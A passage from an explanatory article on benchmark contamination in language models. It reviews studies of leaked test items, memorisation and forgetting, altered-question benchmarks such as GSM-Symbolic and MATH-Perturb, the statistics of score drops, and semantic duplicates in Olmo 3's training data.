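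Size may not be the only reason for the difference. Both models trained on 325 billion tokens, which is about 16 times the Chinchilla amount for the smaller model but only twice the Chinchilla amount for the larger one.

Partial copies, containing only the original sentences or only the translations, had small and inconsistent effects. Even complete copies had no measurable effect for Acehnese, Wolof and Yoruba, which the researchers had left out of the rest of the data. A model apparently needs some knowledge of a language to benefit from leaked translations.

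Long written answers seem to need more copies than multiple-choice answers. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of up to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 problems with worked solutions. With ten copies or fewer, accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without the test set. It jumped at around 100 copies, which made up about 2 per cent of the largest model's training text, a very large share for one test set.

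But for nearly all the models, a single copy made the solutions more predictable than the researchers estimate any amount of training on uncontaminated data would. A test based on token probabilities could therefore detect exposure that has not raised the score.

### Forgetting

Most recent models train on far more text than the Chinchilla ratio calls for. Llama 3 70B trained on more than ten times as much. The extra text weakens the effect of leaked test questions. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, 12 copies of a question gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on 2 times the Chinchilla amount, but no detectable advantage at 15 times the Chinchilla amount.

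To see how this happens, the researchers put all the copies in one early stretch of training. After five further Chinchilla amounts of clean text, the model did no better on the planted questions than on unseen ones, even those it had seen 144 times. The forgetting seems to depend on new text, because it was incomplete when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens instead. They also inserted four copies of four benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, and 87 per cent of that gain disappeared within the first 13 per cent of the remaining training.

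Part of the explanation is *weight decay*, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay, the fraction of an update from step $t_1$ that remains at step $t_2$ is

$$w=\prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda).$$

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003 per cent of what remains of an earlier update, so about 5 per cent is left after 100,000 steps. Models in the experiments forgot faster than this. Bordt and colleagues infer that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. Nobody has tested this directly, and early updates also affect the model by changing later ones.

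Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies of the test questions raised the model's score by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by about 19. The model of similar size in the table gained 16 and 43 points from the same numbers of copies.

Bordt and colleagues and Kocyigit and colleagues both found that copies of test questions had the largest effect on the finished model when they were spread evenly through training, rather than concentrated near the end, even though the effect of early copies fades the most. Unfortunately, developers usually shuffle their data, so a test that many web pages have copied will be spread out this way.

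### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A model that seems to have forgotten a test may still retain something from it. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) gave four small models 25 billion tokens of extra pretraining, with five copies of GSM8K and MBPP near the beginning. By the end, the contaminated models had almost no advantage over clean ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the models or trained them with reinforcement learning, using the benchmarks' training problems but no test items. Afterward, the contaminated models again scored higher than the clean ones, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4.

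Each of these gaps is small enough that it could be due to chance. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, so the difference between two models that each get half of them right has a standard error of nearly 2 points. The agreement across models and benchmarks is stronger evidence than any single gap. After fine-tuning, the contaminated models had an advantage only on the contaminated benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did slightly better on related tests.

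Copies of test questions in the fine-tuning data have a larger effect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on clean examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version fine-tuned on only clean examples. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 21.7 to 40 per cent, so it still failed most of the problems after seeing each one three times. A third version, fine-tuned on 1.2 million clean examples, scored 8 points higher on average than the contaminated one.

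Some of the gain from training on test items may simply come from practice at the task. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, often improved as much from other examples of the same task as from the test items themselves, though it may have been too weak to memorise much. The gains in the table above can't come from practice alone, because practice would also have raised the same model's accuracy on the unseen questions from the same benchmarks.

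### Which claims exact overlap defeats

The item claim still holds if the model was trained on the exact test questions. If that training substantially inflated the score, the new-problem claim fails. The ability claim also loses its support, because a score that does not predict results on similar problems is poor evidence of a wider ability. The comparison claim fails if the difference in inflation between two models could be larger than the gap between their scores.

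Leaked questions often have only a small effect on a score. Accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they can add at most $s(100-a_0)$ points, where $s$ is the fraction of the benchmark that leaked and $a_0$ is the percentage of the leaked questions the model would have got right without the leak. If Nvidia had kept the Nemotron samples that matched 6.0 per cent of the benchmark questions, and the model would have got 80 per cent of those questions right without them, the samples could have added no more than 1.2 points. A model that would score 95 per cent without help can gain at most 5 points even if the whole benchmark leaks.

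A few copies of the test questions early in a long pretraining run probably add even less, at least before fine-tuning. That judgement is based on experiments with models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Larger models memorise more from the same text but usually train on more text, so the effect in the largest models is hard to predict.

How much inflation is acceptable also depends on the test. A gain of 1.2 points on MMLU is several times the standard error and could reverse the order of two models with close scores. Chance variation would hide the same gain on one year's AIME, though a single leaked problem out of 30 can add 3.3 points.

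## What a lower score on altered questions shows

Outsiders cannot retrain a model with the leaked questions removed to see how it would have scored, but they can alter the questions and use the model's new score as a substitute. If the model saw the originals, it is now being tested on altered versions (variant exposure) instead of the same questions (exact overlap), so a remembered answer may no longer help. A drop from 90 per cent on a published test to 60 per cent on an altered copy suggests memorisation, but it could also occur because the altered questions are harder or, on a small test, by chance.

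### Four ways to alter a question

The stamp problem, with its 5-cent and 9-cent stamps and its answer of 31, can illustrate the main kinds of change.

| Change | Altered stamp problem | Correct answer | What a model that understood the original should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Using only stamps worth 5 and 9 cents, what is the greatest whole number of cents that Nadia can't make up?" | 31 | Give the same answer |
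| New names or numbers | Omar has 8-cent and 13-cent stamps | 83 | Repeat the method with the new values |
| Irrelevant clause | Nadia's stamp album has 12 pages | 31 | Ignore the clause |
| New method needed | Nadia also has 13-cent stamps | 21 | Notice that the old formula no longer applies |

A paraphrase or an irrelevant clause leaves the answer at 31, so a model that recognises the question can still answer from memory. New numbers make the remembered answer wrong, but a remembered method still works. Adding 13-cent stamps makes both useless, because the formula $ab-a-b$ works only for two stamp values. A model that still answers 31 has probably solved the old problem instead of the new one. Any other wrong answer is poor evidence that the model never understood the original, because the new problem may have been too hard for it.

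### Functional MATH and GSM-Symbolic

*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, early 2024) reported one of the first large tests of this kind. The researchers rewrote 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH as short programs that can each produce any number of versions of a problem, with new values and matching answers. They generated three new versions of the test and gave a model credit for a problem only if it solved the original and all three new versions. Under this rule, GPT-4's score fell from 25.98 to 10.82 per cent, a relative loss of 58 per cent. Other models lost up to 80 per cent of their scores.

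The scoring rule exaggerates the loss. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 original problems and 50 of the 100 altered ones, but only 40 in both forms. It did equally well on both tests, but its score under the rule is 40, a loss of 20 per cent. The rule gives no credit for a problem that the model solves only in its altered form. Requiring three altered versions seems to have mattered less, since the loss with one was already close to the loss with three. Srivastava and colleagues also note that their programs occasionally produced numbers of ten digits or more, and that the automatic marker could reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. They expected better prompting to shrink the gap, because their simple prompts did not ask the models to reason step by step.

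*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024), a study from Apple, turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. It filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test, and ran 25 models on all of them. It also made versions with an irrelevant clause. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis from his total.

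The table shows some of the results, in per cent. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across the 50 versions.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (Microsoft) | 53 | 41.4 (3.6) | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (Microsoft) | 88 | 82.1 (3.4) | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 92 | 88.3 (2.6) | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95 | 94.9 (1.9) | 63.1 |
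| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 93 | 94.5 (1.6) | 66.0 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96 | 92.7 (1.8) | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was on the high side of the scores on the altered ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and also proposed a much broader one, that current models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data. Either explanation could hold without the other, since a model that has memorised GSM8K might still reason well about new problems, and one that has never seen it might still rely on imitation.

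### MATH-Perturb and the Putnam problems

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the solution method unchanged. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also tests models on problems where the original method no longer works. Twelve PhD students wrote two altered versions of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems, changing as few words as they could. Both versions had new answers, but the original method still solved only one of them.

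Most of the 18 models did slightly worse on the versions that kept the method than on the originals, and a few did better. Every model did much worse on the versions that needed a new method. GPT-4o scored 67.0 per cent on the originals, 62.0 on the versions that kept the method and 39.4 on those that needed a new one. o1-mini scored 94.3, 95.0 and 78.5.

The Putnam competition, for university students in North America, is harder than the contests that supplied the problems in MATH. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, altered all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024. Four versions of each problem change only the variable names, which range from helpful descriptions to random strings of letters. The fifth changes the mathematical setting and the answer but is meant to keep the overall plan of the proof. Across 18 models, helpful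 names made almost no difference to accuracy, and the other names lowered it a little. The fifth version lowered it much more, even for the strongest models tested.

### From a lower score to a memorised test

Anyone who takes a drop like these as evidence that a model memorised the original questions is relying on three premises:

1. The altered questions are as hard as the originals for a model that has seen neither.
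2. The drop is larger than chance would produce.
3. Memory of the originals explains the drop better than any alternative.

#### Equal difficulty

The first premise, that the altered questions are as hard as the originals, is false for the MATH-Perturb problems that need a new method, because the annotators made them harder on purpose. It is also doubtful for some of the Putnam problems. One original asks for the best proportions of a buoy made of two cones, and the answer is a height-to-radius ratio of $\tfrac{2}{5}\sqrt5$. In the altered version the buoy has one cone. The steps are the same, but the last one requires solving $15x^3-32x^2+96x-128=0$, which has no comparably simple solution.

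The concern with GSM-Symbolic is that its questions may use larger numbers than the originals. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov examined a published template about a child's toys in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025). The original question has 62 toys, but the template sets the total between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce the original. They measured how often two models make mistakes when adding numbers of different lengths, and used these error rates to predict the effect of the larger numbers. They predicted that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1 per cent of the time with the template's numbers, and 86.6 per cent with numbers closer to the original. That difference of 4.5 points is not far below the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B the predicted difference was only 0.8 points.

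Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that numbers were generally larger across the whole set of altered questions, not just in one template. Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated this problem and reported that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, and that two of the models they tested could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. Their defence is reasonable for models that are good at arithmetic, but not for weaker ones.

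Wording can also affect difficulty. In *Confounders in Instance Variation for the Analysis of Data Contamination*, Mehrbakhsh, Garigliotti and colleagues (2024) asked a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to add pairs of numbers, using seven phrasings of the request. "Find the sum of" gave the best results, and "Perform an addition operation on the numerical values" gave the worst. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on some of the pairs, it did better, for sums of certain lengths, on new pairs in an easy phrasing than on trained pairs in a hard one. A tester who compared only those two results would have concluded that the model had never seen the trained pairs. Conversely, if a tester's rewording is harder than the original, a model that has never seen the original questions will look contaminated.

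#### Chance

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 original questions correctly and 86 of the altered versions. If the two tests were independent samples, the standard errors of the scores would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90\times0.10}{100}}=3.0\text{ points}\quad\text{and}\quad\sqrt{\frac{0.86\times0.14}{100}}=3.5\text{ points}.$$

The standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{3.0^2+3.5^2}=4.6$ points. The drop of 4 points is smaller than that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least as large more than a third of the time. The true uncertainty may be even larger. The paper *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that the usual formulas tend to understate uncertainty when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

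The two tests are not really independent, though, because each altered question is a version of one of the originals. A paired comparison takes advantage of this. It looks only at the questions where the model's result changed, so differences in difficulty from one question to another no longer add noise. Let $b$ be the number of questions that went from right to wrong and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. On a test of $n$ questions the drop is $b-c$ questions, with a standard error of

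$$\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If four questions went from right to wrong and none went the other way, the standard error is 2.0 questions, and the drop is about twice that. If 12 went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, the drop is still four questions, but the standard error is 4.5, so the drop is unremarkable. Even in the first case, four changes are very few. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all four would go the same way one time in eight.

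It also helps to generate many versions of each question, as GSM-Symbolic does. If a model doesn't remember the original test and the new versions are equally hard, its score on the original should be similar to its scores on the new versions, as GPT-4o's is. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above its average on the 50 new versions. That would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so one or two of 25 uncontaminated models should show a gap like this. Phi-2's original score is 3.3 standard deviations above its average, a gap far too large to attribute to chance.

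Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for nearly all their models, but they used a test that treats the original score as exact. With 50 new versions, the average for Phi-3.5-mini has a standard error of about half a point, so a one-point drop would have counted as significant. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for chance in both scores and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the altered questions, while one did significantly better. Two of those four results may be due to mistakes in the published table, which gives two different versions of Gemma 7B identical scores on the altered questions, and does the same for two versions of Llama 3 8B. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since acknowledged that their drops are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, though they do not think extensive testing of this kind adds much to their study.

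Ivanova and colleagues lacked results for individual questions, so they could not pair them. Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that gives every template its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 changed significantly, before any correction for testing so many models. The other 12 may still have memorised answers, because a test based on only 100 original questions will often miss a real drop of 5 points.

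As a group, the models still seem to do a little worse on the altered questions. Ivanova and colleagues compared seven models from different families and found a decline that was barely significant with the largest model from each family and just short of significance with the smallest. But pooling the models can't show whether they had memorised the originals, because all their scores would also have fallen if the altered questions were slightly harder.

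#### Memory and its rivals

Phi-2's score fell on the altered questions by more than chance can explain, but memorizing the original questions may not be the reason. When Długosz and colleagues asked the model to write a short Python program for each question and then ran the program, the drop disappeared. This suggests that the model could set up the altered problems but made arithmetic mistakes. In four of the eight models with significant drops, the size of the numbers in the questions was enough to account for the drop.

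For two other models, Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the drop in score except patterns learned in training. But the drop disappeared when they reworded the eight solved examples in the original prompt, which were written in the usual GSM8K style. That familiar style may help the models recall GSM8K answers, or, as the researchers acknowledge, the models may just be very sensitive to formatting.

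This kind of fragility can't explain why a model does better on the published version of a question than on nearly all the altered ones, because a random change of wording should help about as often as it hurts. The published version must be easier or clearer than the rest, or the model must have seen it.

MATH-Perturb has a better way to separate memory from difficulty. Huang and colleagues altered problems from both the test portion of MATH and its training portion, which developers may use freely. A model's score should fall on both portions if the alterations made the problems harder, but mainly on the training portion if the model remembers what it trained on. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the versions that kept the original method.

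| Model | Training portion, original | Training portion, altered | Test portion, original | Test portion, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 |

MetaMath, a small mathematics model, solved 53 of the 164 original problems from the training portion but only 12 of their altered versions. On the 115 problems from the test portion, it solved 6 originals and 9 altered versions. This pattern is hard to explain without memorization. Llama 3.1 8B shows a milder version of it, and o1-mini barely shows it.

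Comparing models can help distinguish contamination from added difficulty. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (2025) applied a combination of automatic changes to the programs in two coding benchmarks. Many models lost 30 to 50 per cent on one, CodeNet. Harder questions could explain a general fall, but three of the Qwen2.5-Coder models also changed places in the ranking. Contamination is plausible because CodeNet came out a month before the developers of Qwen2.5-Coder finished collecting their data, but these models might also have been worse than their rivals at reading unusual code.

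Wrong answers sometimes provide more direct evidence. In one MATH problem, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that the three were sitting together, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three also speak in a fixed order, and the first and third speakers must have been sitting on either side of the second, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, sometimes still answered 1/12, ignoring the new condition. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors and attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's mistakes and 25 per cent of Claude's to this sort of confusion.

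They found almost no cases of a model reciting an old solution word for word. Instead, the models seemed to apply a familiar method without checking whether it still fitted. A model could learn to do this from many similar problems without ever having seen the original, so these errors are weaker evidence than MetaMath's results that the exact questions were in the training data. Memorized solutions also seem unlikely to explain most of the decline on the altered Putnam problems, because Hao and colleagues had to scan most of the originals from printed books and argue that web crawls contain few accurate copies.

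### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

Recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and superficial changes to a question now seem to affect them very little. Hao and colleagues cite a 2026 study that made 13 kinds of textual change to AIME problems and found the leading models largely resilient. The early reasoning models tested in MATH-Perturb could already handle new numbers. They did worse when the changes affected the mathematics itself, and stronger models also did worse on altered Putnam problems, but in both cases the altered problems may have been harder than the originals.

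The largest drop in accuracy in Apple's GSM-Symbolic came from adding an irrelevant clause to the questions. The drop was well beyond chance in every model, and arithmetic could not explain it. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, repeats the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the replication used Opus 4.6 to write new ones, of which 945 were usable. Accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024.

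Many of the added clauses were relevant, however. In one question, Qasim scores several three-point baskets, and in the added clause officials later reclassify three of them as two-pointers, which should lower his total. The replication used GPT-5.5 to check every clause, and it classified only 117 as irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

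This is good evidence that flawed questions caused much of the drop in the replication, but it is less conclusive about the original study. A clause that one language model classifies as irrelevant probably won't affect other models' answers, so the filter may have kept the easiest cases. A second, more lenient check by Opus reduces this concern, because it kept about 36 per cent of the clauses and there was still no significant drop. According to the post, the models were right to treat an added detail as possibly relevant, since people usually mention things for a reason. That is a fair defence in Qasim's case, but the models that subtracted the small kiwis made a mistake, because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

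### Passing and failing altered questions

A model whose score doesn't drop may still have seen the test, because memory adds points only on questions that the model could not have solved anyway. If it remembers a fraction $r$ of the original answers and can solve a fraction $a$ of such questions without help, and the two are unrelated, its drop on equally hard versions with new answers is

$$r(1-a).$$

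MetaMath's fall from 32.3 to 7.3 per cent on the training portion implies that it had memorised about 27 per cent of the answers. If o1-mini had memorised the same share, its score would have dropped by only about 2 points. With 164 problems, random variation could easily hide a drop that small. Altered questions therefore reveal memorisation best in weak models. In a strong model, a steady score mostly shows that any memorisation did not raise the score by much.

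What a lower score shows depends on how the questions were altered. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) describes a method for reusing leaked tests that paraphrases the questions or translates them into another language and back. The answers stay the same, so a model can still give a memorised answer if it matches the reworded question to the original. Changing the numbers prevents this, but the score still can't show whether the model learned the method by training on other versions of the same question. Altered questions also become seen questions once a developer trains on them. Srivastava and colleagues planned for this by keeping their programs private and releasing new versions of the test every three months.

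A large drop is also ambiguous, because the formula gives one only when a model both remembers many answers and can solve few of the questions without them. MetaMath's large drop is therefore a sign of both memorisation and weak mathematics. If the model had remembered the same answers but been better at mathematics, its score would have barely fallen.

A capable model can also fail an altered question because it remembers the original. One MATH problem asks for every whole number that satisfies an equation, and its altered version has a different equation and asks only for the smallest solution, which is 10. Huang and colleagues gave the altered problem to o1-mini 20 times. It answered correctly 15 times and listed all the solutions the other five times, as the original problem had asked.

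## Training on rewritten versions of the test questions

A model can also train on a variant of a question and then be tested on the original. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), by Shuo Yang, Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues, is an early study of this. They fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on reworded questions from tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, and scores on the original questions rose. Standard word-matching filters did not catch the reworded questions. In 2024 Riddell, Ni and Cohan counted how often questions from two coding benchmarks had close equivalents in public training data, and compared the counts with how well models answered. Both studies looked for gains on questions that had variants in the training data, while Spiesberger and colleagues also examined the rest of the benchmark.

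### What counts as a semantic duplicate

A semantic duplicate of a test question contains what is needed to solve it, even if the two look very different. One exercise in MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain list. The benchmark's own solution keeps a stack of lists that it has yet to unpack, takes elements off the end one at a time, and reverses the result. A piece of code in Olmo 3's pretraining data does the same job with a function that calls itself on each inner list it finds. The two programs share almost no lines, but a programmer who had learned either one could do the exercise.

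Another MBPP exercise is to check whether two lists share any element, and the matching training example is to find all the elements they share. The pair counts because anyone who can produce the full list can check whether it is empty. It would not count if the easier task were in the training data and the harder one in the benchmark.

Some pairs are debatable. One MBPP exercise is to find the greatest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any unbroken stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. Its match in the training data is to find the largest sum of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same program solves both once each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but the solver has to think of that step. Whether learning one is enough to solve the other probably depends on how capable the learner is.

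The definition also compares only the tasks, so a training example can count as a duplicate even if its solution is wrong. One C function matches MBPP's exercise on the volume of a sphere, but it divides 4 by 3 as whole numbers, gets 1, and returns a volume a quarter too small. A model could still learn the right formula from it. A duplicate from CodeForces, a website for programming contests, is less helpful. It describes a game in which Bob tries to keep Alice's total low, but the program has Bob choose the moves that make her total high.

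A language model sorted 2,350 of the duplicates by how they differ from the test item:

| Relation to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Almost word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Complementary task, such as keeping what the other discards | 1.6% | 4.1% |
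| More general task | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the top four rows, which make up 27 per cent of the CodeForces duplicates and 30 per cent of the MBPP ones, are restatements of the test question. The others are different problems that teach the same thing. They can arise without anyone copying or rewriting a benchmark, since programmers were writing code to flatten lists, for example, long before MBPP existed. Any model trained on much Python will therefore have seen duplicates of MBPP questions.

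### Duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

To find these pairs, Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They embedded every text and test item, then ranked the texts by cosine similarity to each item. From the closest 0.1 per cent in each of five datasets, they took either the 100 nearest texts or 100 at random. They used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each text was a semantic duplicate of the test item, and rechecked the flagged ones with the stronger Gemini 3 Pro.

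Every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate among its 100 nearest texts, and so did 75.9 per cent of the 468 CodeForces problems. The nearest text was a duplicate for 90 per cent of the MBPP exercises and 28.4 per cent of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, and only a few of ZebraLogic apart from the word-for-word copies in the reinforcement learning data.

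The researchers labelled 190 pairs to check the judge. It recognised at least 96 per cent of the exact and equivalent pairs but missed 30.4 per cent of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was the more general one. They therefore call their figures lower bounds. They also searched only 1 per cent of the pretraining text.

False matches push the other way, though, and they matter more than usual here because a single match is enough to count a test item as duplicated. If a judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of unrelated problems, the chance that it accepts at least one out of 100 is

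$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

This hardly affects the MBPP result, because about 40 per cent of the close matches for MBPP were duplicates, far more than mistakes could account for. For CodeForces, the researchers confirmed only 1,150 pairs across all 468 problems. The judge rejected all 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs in their check, but that is too few to rule out an error rate of 1 or 2 per cent. The 76 per cent figure for CodeForces is therefore less certain than the 100 per cent for MBPP, although the second judge should have removed many false matches and a search of the remaining pretraining text would very likely find more real ones.

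### Filters that miss the duplicates

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran several published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had confirmed. The table shows the share each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's rule: 50 matching characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3's rule: 13 matching words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
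| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| These and three other methods together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison may slightly understate how well the filters work, because the Olmo team had already filtered its data and may have removed some duplicates that word matching could catch. But better settings would not help much, because a filter that compares wording cannot match a recursive program with one that uses a stack.

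Filters that compare meaning, such as Nvidia's, do better. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned two smaller models on their judge's labels. On pairs held out from training, these models found 89 per cent of the MBPP duplicates and 84 per cent of the CodeForces ones, and about 97 per cent of the pairs they flagged were duplicates. These rates assume the judge's labels are correct, and the smaller models may share its mistakes. A developer might hesitate to use such a filter because it would remove ordinary programming lessons along with the rewritten test questions.

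Outsiders can check for contamination only indirectly when a model's training data is private. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model relay a test question as fully as it could to a second copy, which answered it. In a second condition, several copies each dropped part of the question, reworded it and added irrelevant material, and the answering copy worked from their combined output. If the benchmark is uncontaminated, the garbled versions should not produce better results, but for many of the models they sometimes did. Song and colleagues suggest that the fragments helped the models recall the test. That is possible, but several rewordings could also help a model that had never seen the test, since one copy may keep a detail that another drops. With only 100 questions, each score also has a standard error of up to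 5 percentage points.

### Training on half of a benchmark

To test whether training on duplicates raises scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on exact copies or semantic duplicates of one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original questions from both halves. The fine-tuning data contained no copies or duplicates of the other half (the held-out items). Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers that the model trained on.

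They made the duplicates differently for each benchmark:

- Each MuSR mystery comes from a logic tree, which sets out the facts that point to one of two suspects. The researchers generated a new story from the same tree, or changed branches that did not affect the answer.
- For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the clues, shuffled their order, or replaced whole categories, so that colours became shapes.
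- For MBPP, Opus reworded each exercise five times and wrote alternative Python solutions.

Each benchmark also had a control, a second test meant to measure a similar ability. The control score would stay flat if the generalisation was shallow. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the starting score is the same for both halves.

| Benchmark | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
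|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | New stories from the same trees | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | All three changes at once | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| MBPP | None | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
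| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

#### MuSR

The MuSR result is the clearest. Accuracy rose by about 20 points, and by as much on mysteries with no duplicate in the training data as on the others. Memory of particular answers can't explain that. The model seems to have learned how to work through mysteries of this type, and it learned more from a stronger model's answers. Opus solves 91.6 per cent of the mysteries, and models trained on its answers reached about 87 per cent. Models trained on answers from GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84 per cent, reached about 82. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating Opus's reasoning, which a duplicate picked up by accident from a web page would not provide.

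The researchers also fine-tuned Olmo on the texts in its own training data that were nearest to the MuSR questions without being duplicates. Accuracy barely changed, and they infer that similarity of topic is not enough to raise it. The MuSR result is weak evidence for this, because the nearest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR mystery. MBPP is a fairer test because it has many close neighbours in the training data. Fine-tuning on its non-duplicates brought accuracy on the unseen half to 48.8 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for duplicates, but that difference is only about one standard error.

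#### ZebraLogic

Training on semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic. Paraphrases changed the score by at most 2 points, and applying all three changes at once lowered it by more than 8 points on both halves. The researchers suspect that the combined changes made the puzzles, and Opus's reasoning about them, too different in style from the test. Training on exact copies did help, raising accuracy on the unseen half by 6.5 points. But Olmo's reinforcement learning data already contained about half of the puzzles word for word, so many of the "unseen" ones were not new to the model.

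#### MBPP

On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied exercises, while semantic duplicates helped about equally with the duplicated exercises and the unseen ones. The duplicates also raised the score on the control, HumanEval, by 11.7 points, more than on MBPP, so by the researchers' own definition this is not shallow generalisation. If the before and after scores count as independent samples, the HumanEval gain is about 2.2 standard errors and the 7-point gain on unseen MBPP exercises is about 1.5, which makes the HumanEval gain the better established. One possible reason for the HumanEval gain is that Opus wrote several different solutions to each exercise and explained each line in a comment above it, which makes good training material whatever the test.

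#### How shallow were the gains?

For the other two benchmarks, the controls were too weak to show whether the gains were shallow. The MuSR control, TrueDetective, consists of much harder detective puzzles. Olmo started at 28 per cent on it, and guessing would get about 24, so the model could have improved a good deal at simpler mysteries without raising its TrueDetective score. The ZebraLogic control, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions, which there is little reason to expect logic-puzzle practice to help with. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the unchanged control scores only weak evidence that the gains did not transfer.

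There is strong evidence for MuSR that training on rewritten versions of some questions can improve results on the others. The evidence that this improvement doesn't extend to other benchmarks is much weaker, and the MBPP result contradicts that claim.

### Training at an estimated natural rate

Nobody trains a model mainly on duplicates of one test, so Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the MuSR experiment with a more realistic dose. They estimated it from the MBPP search. About 40 per cent of the texts among the closest 0.1 per cent were duplicates, and

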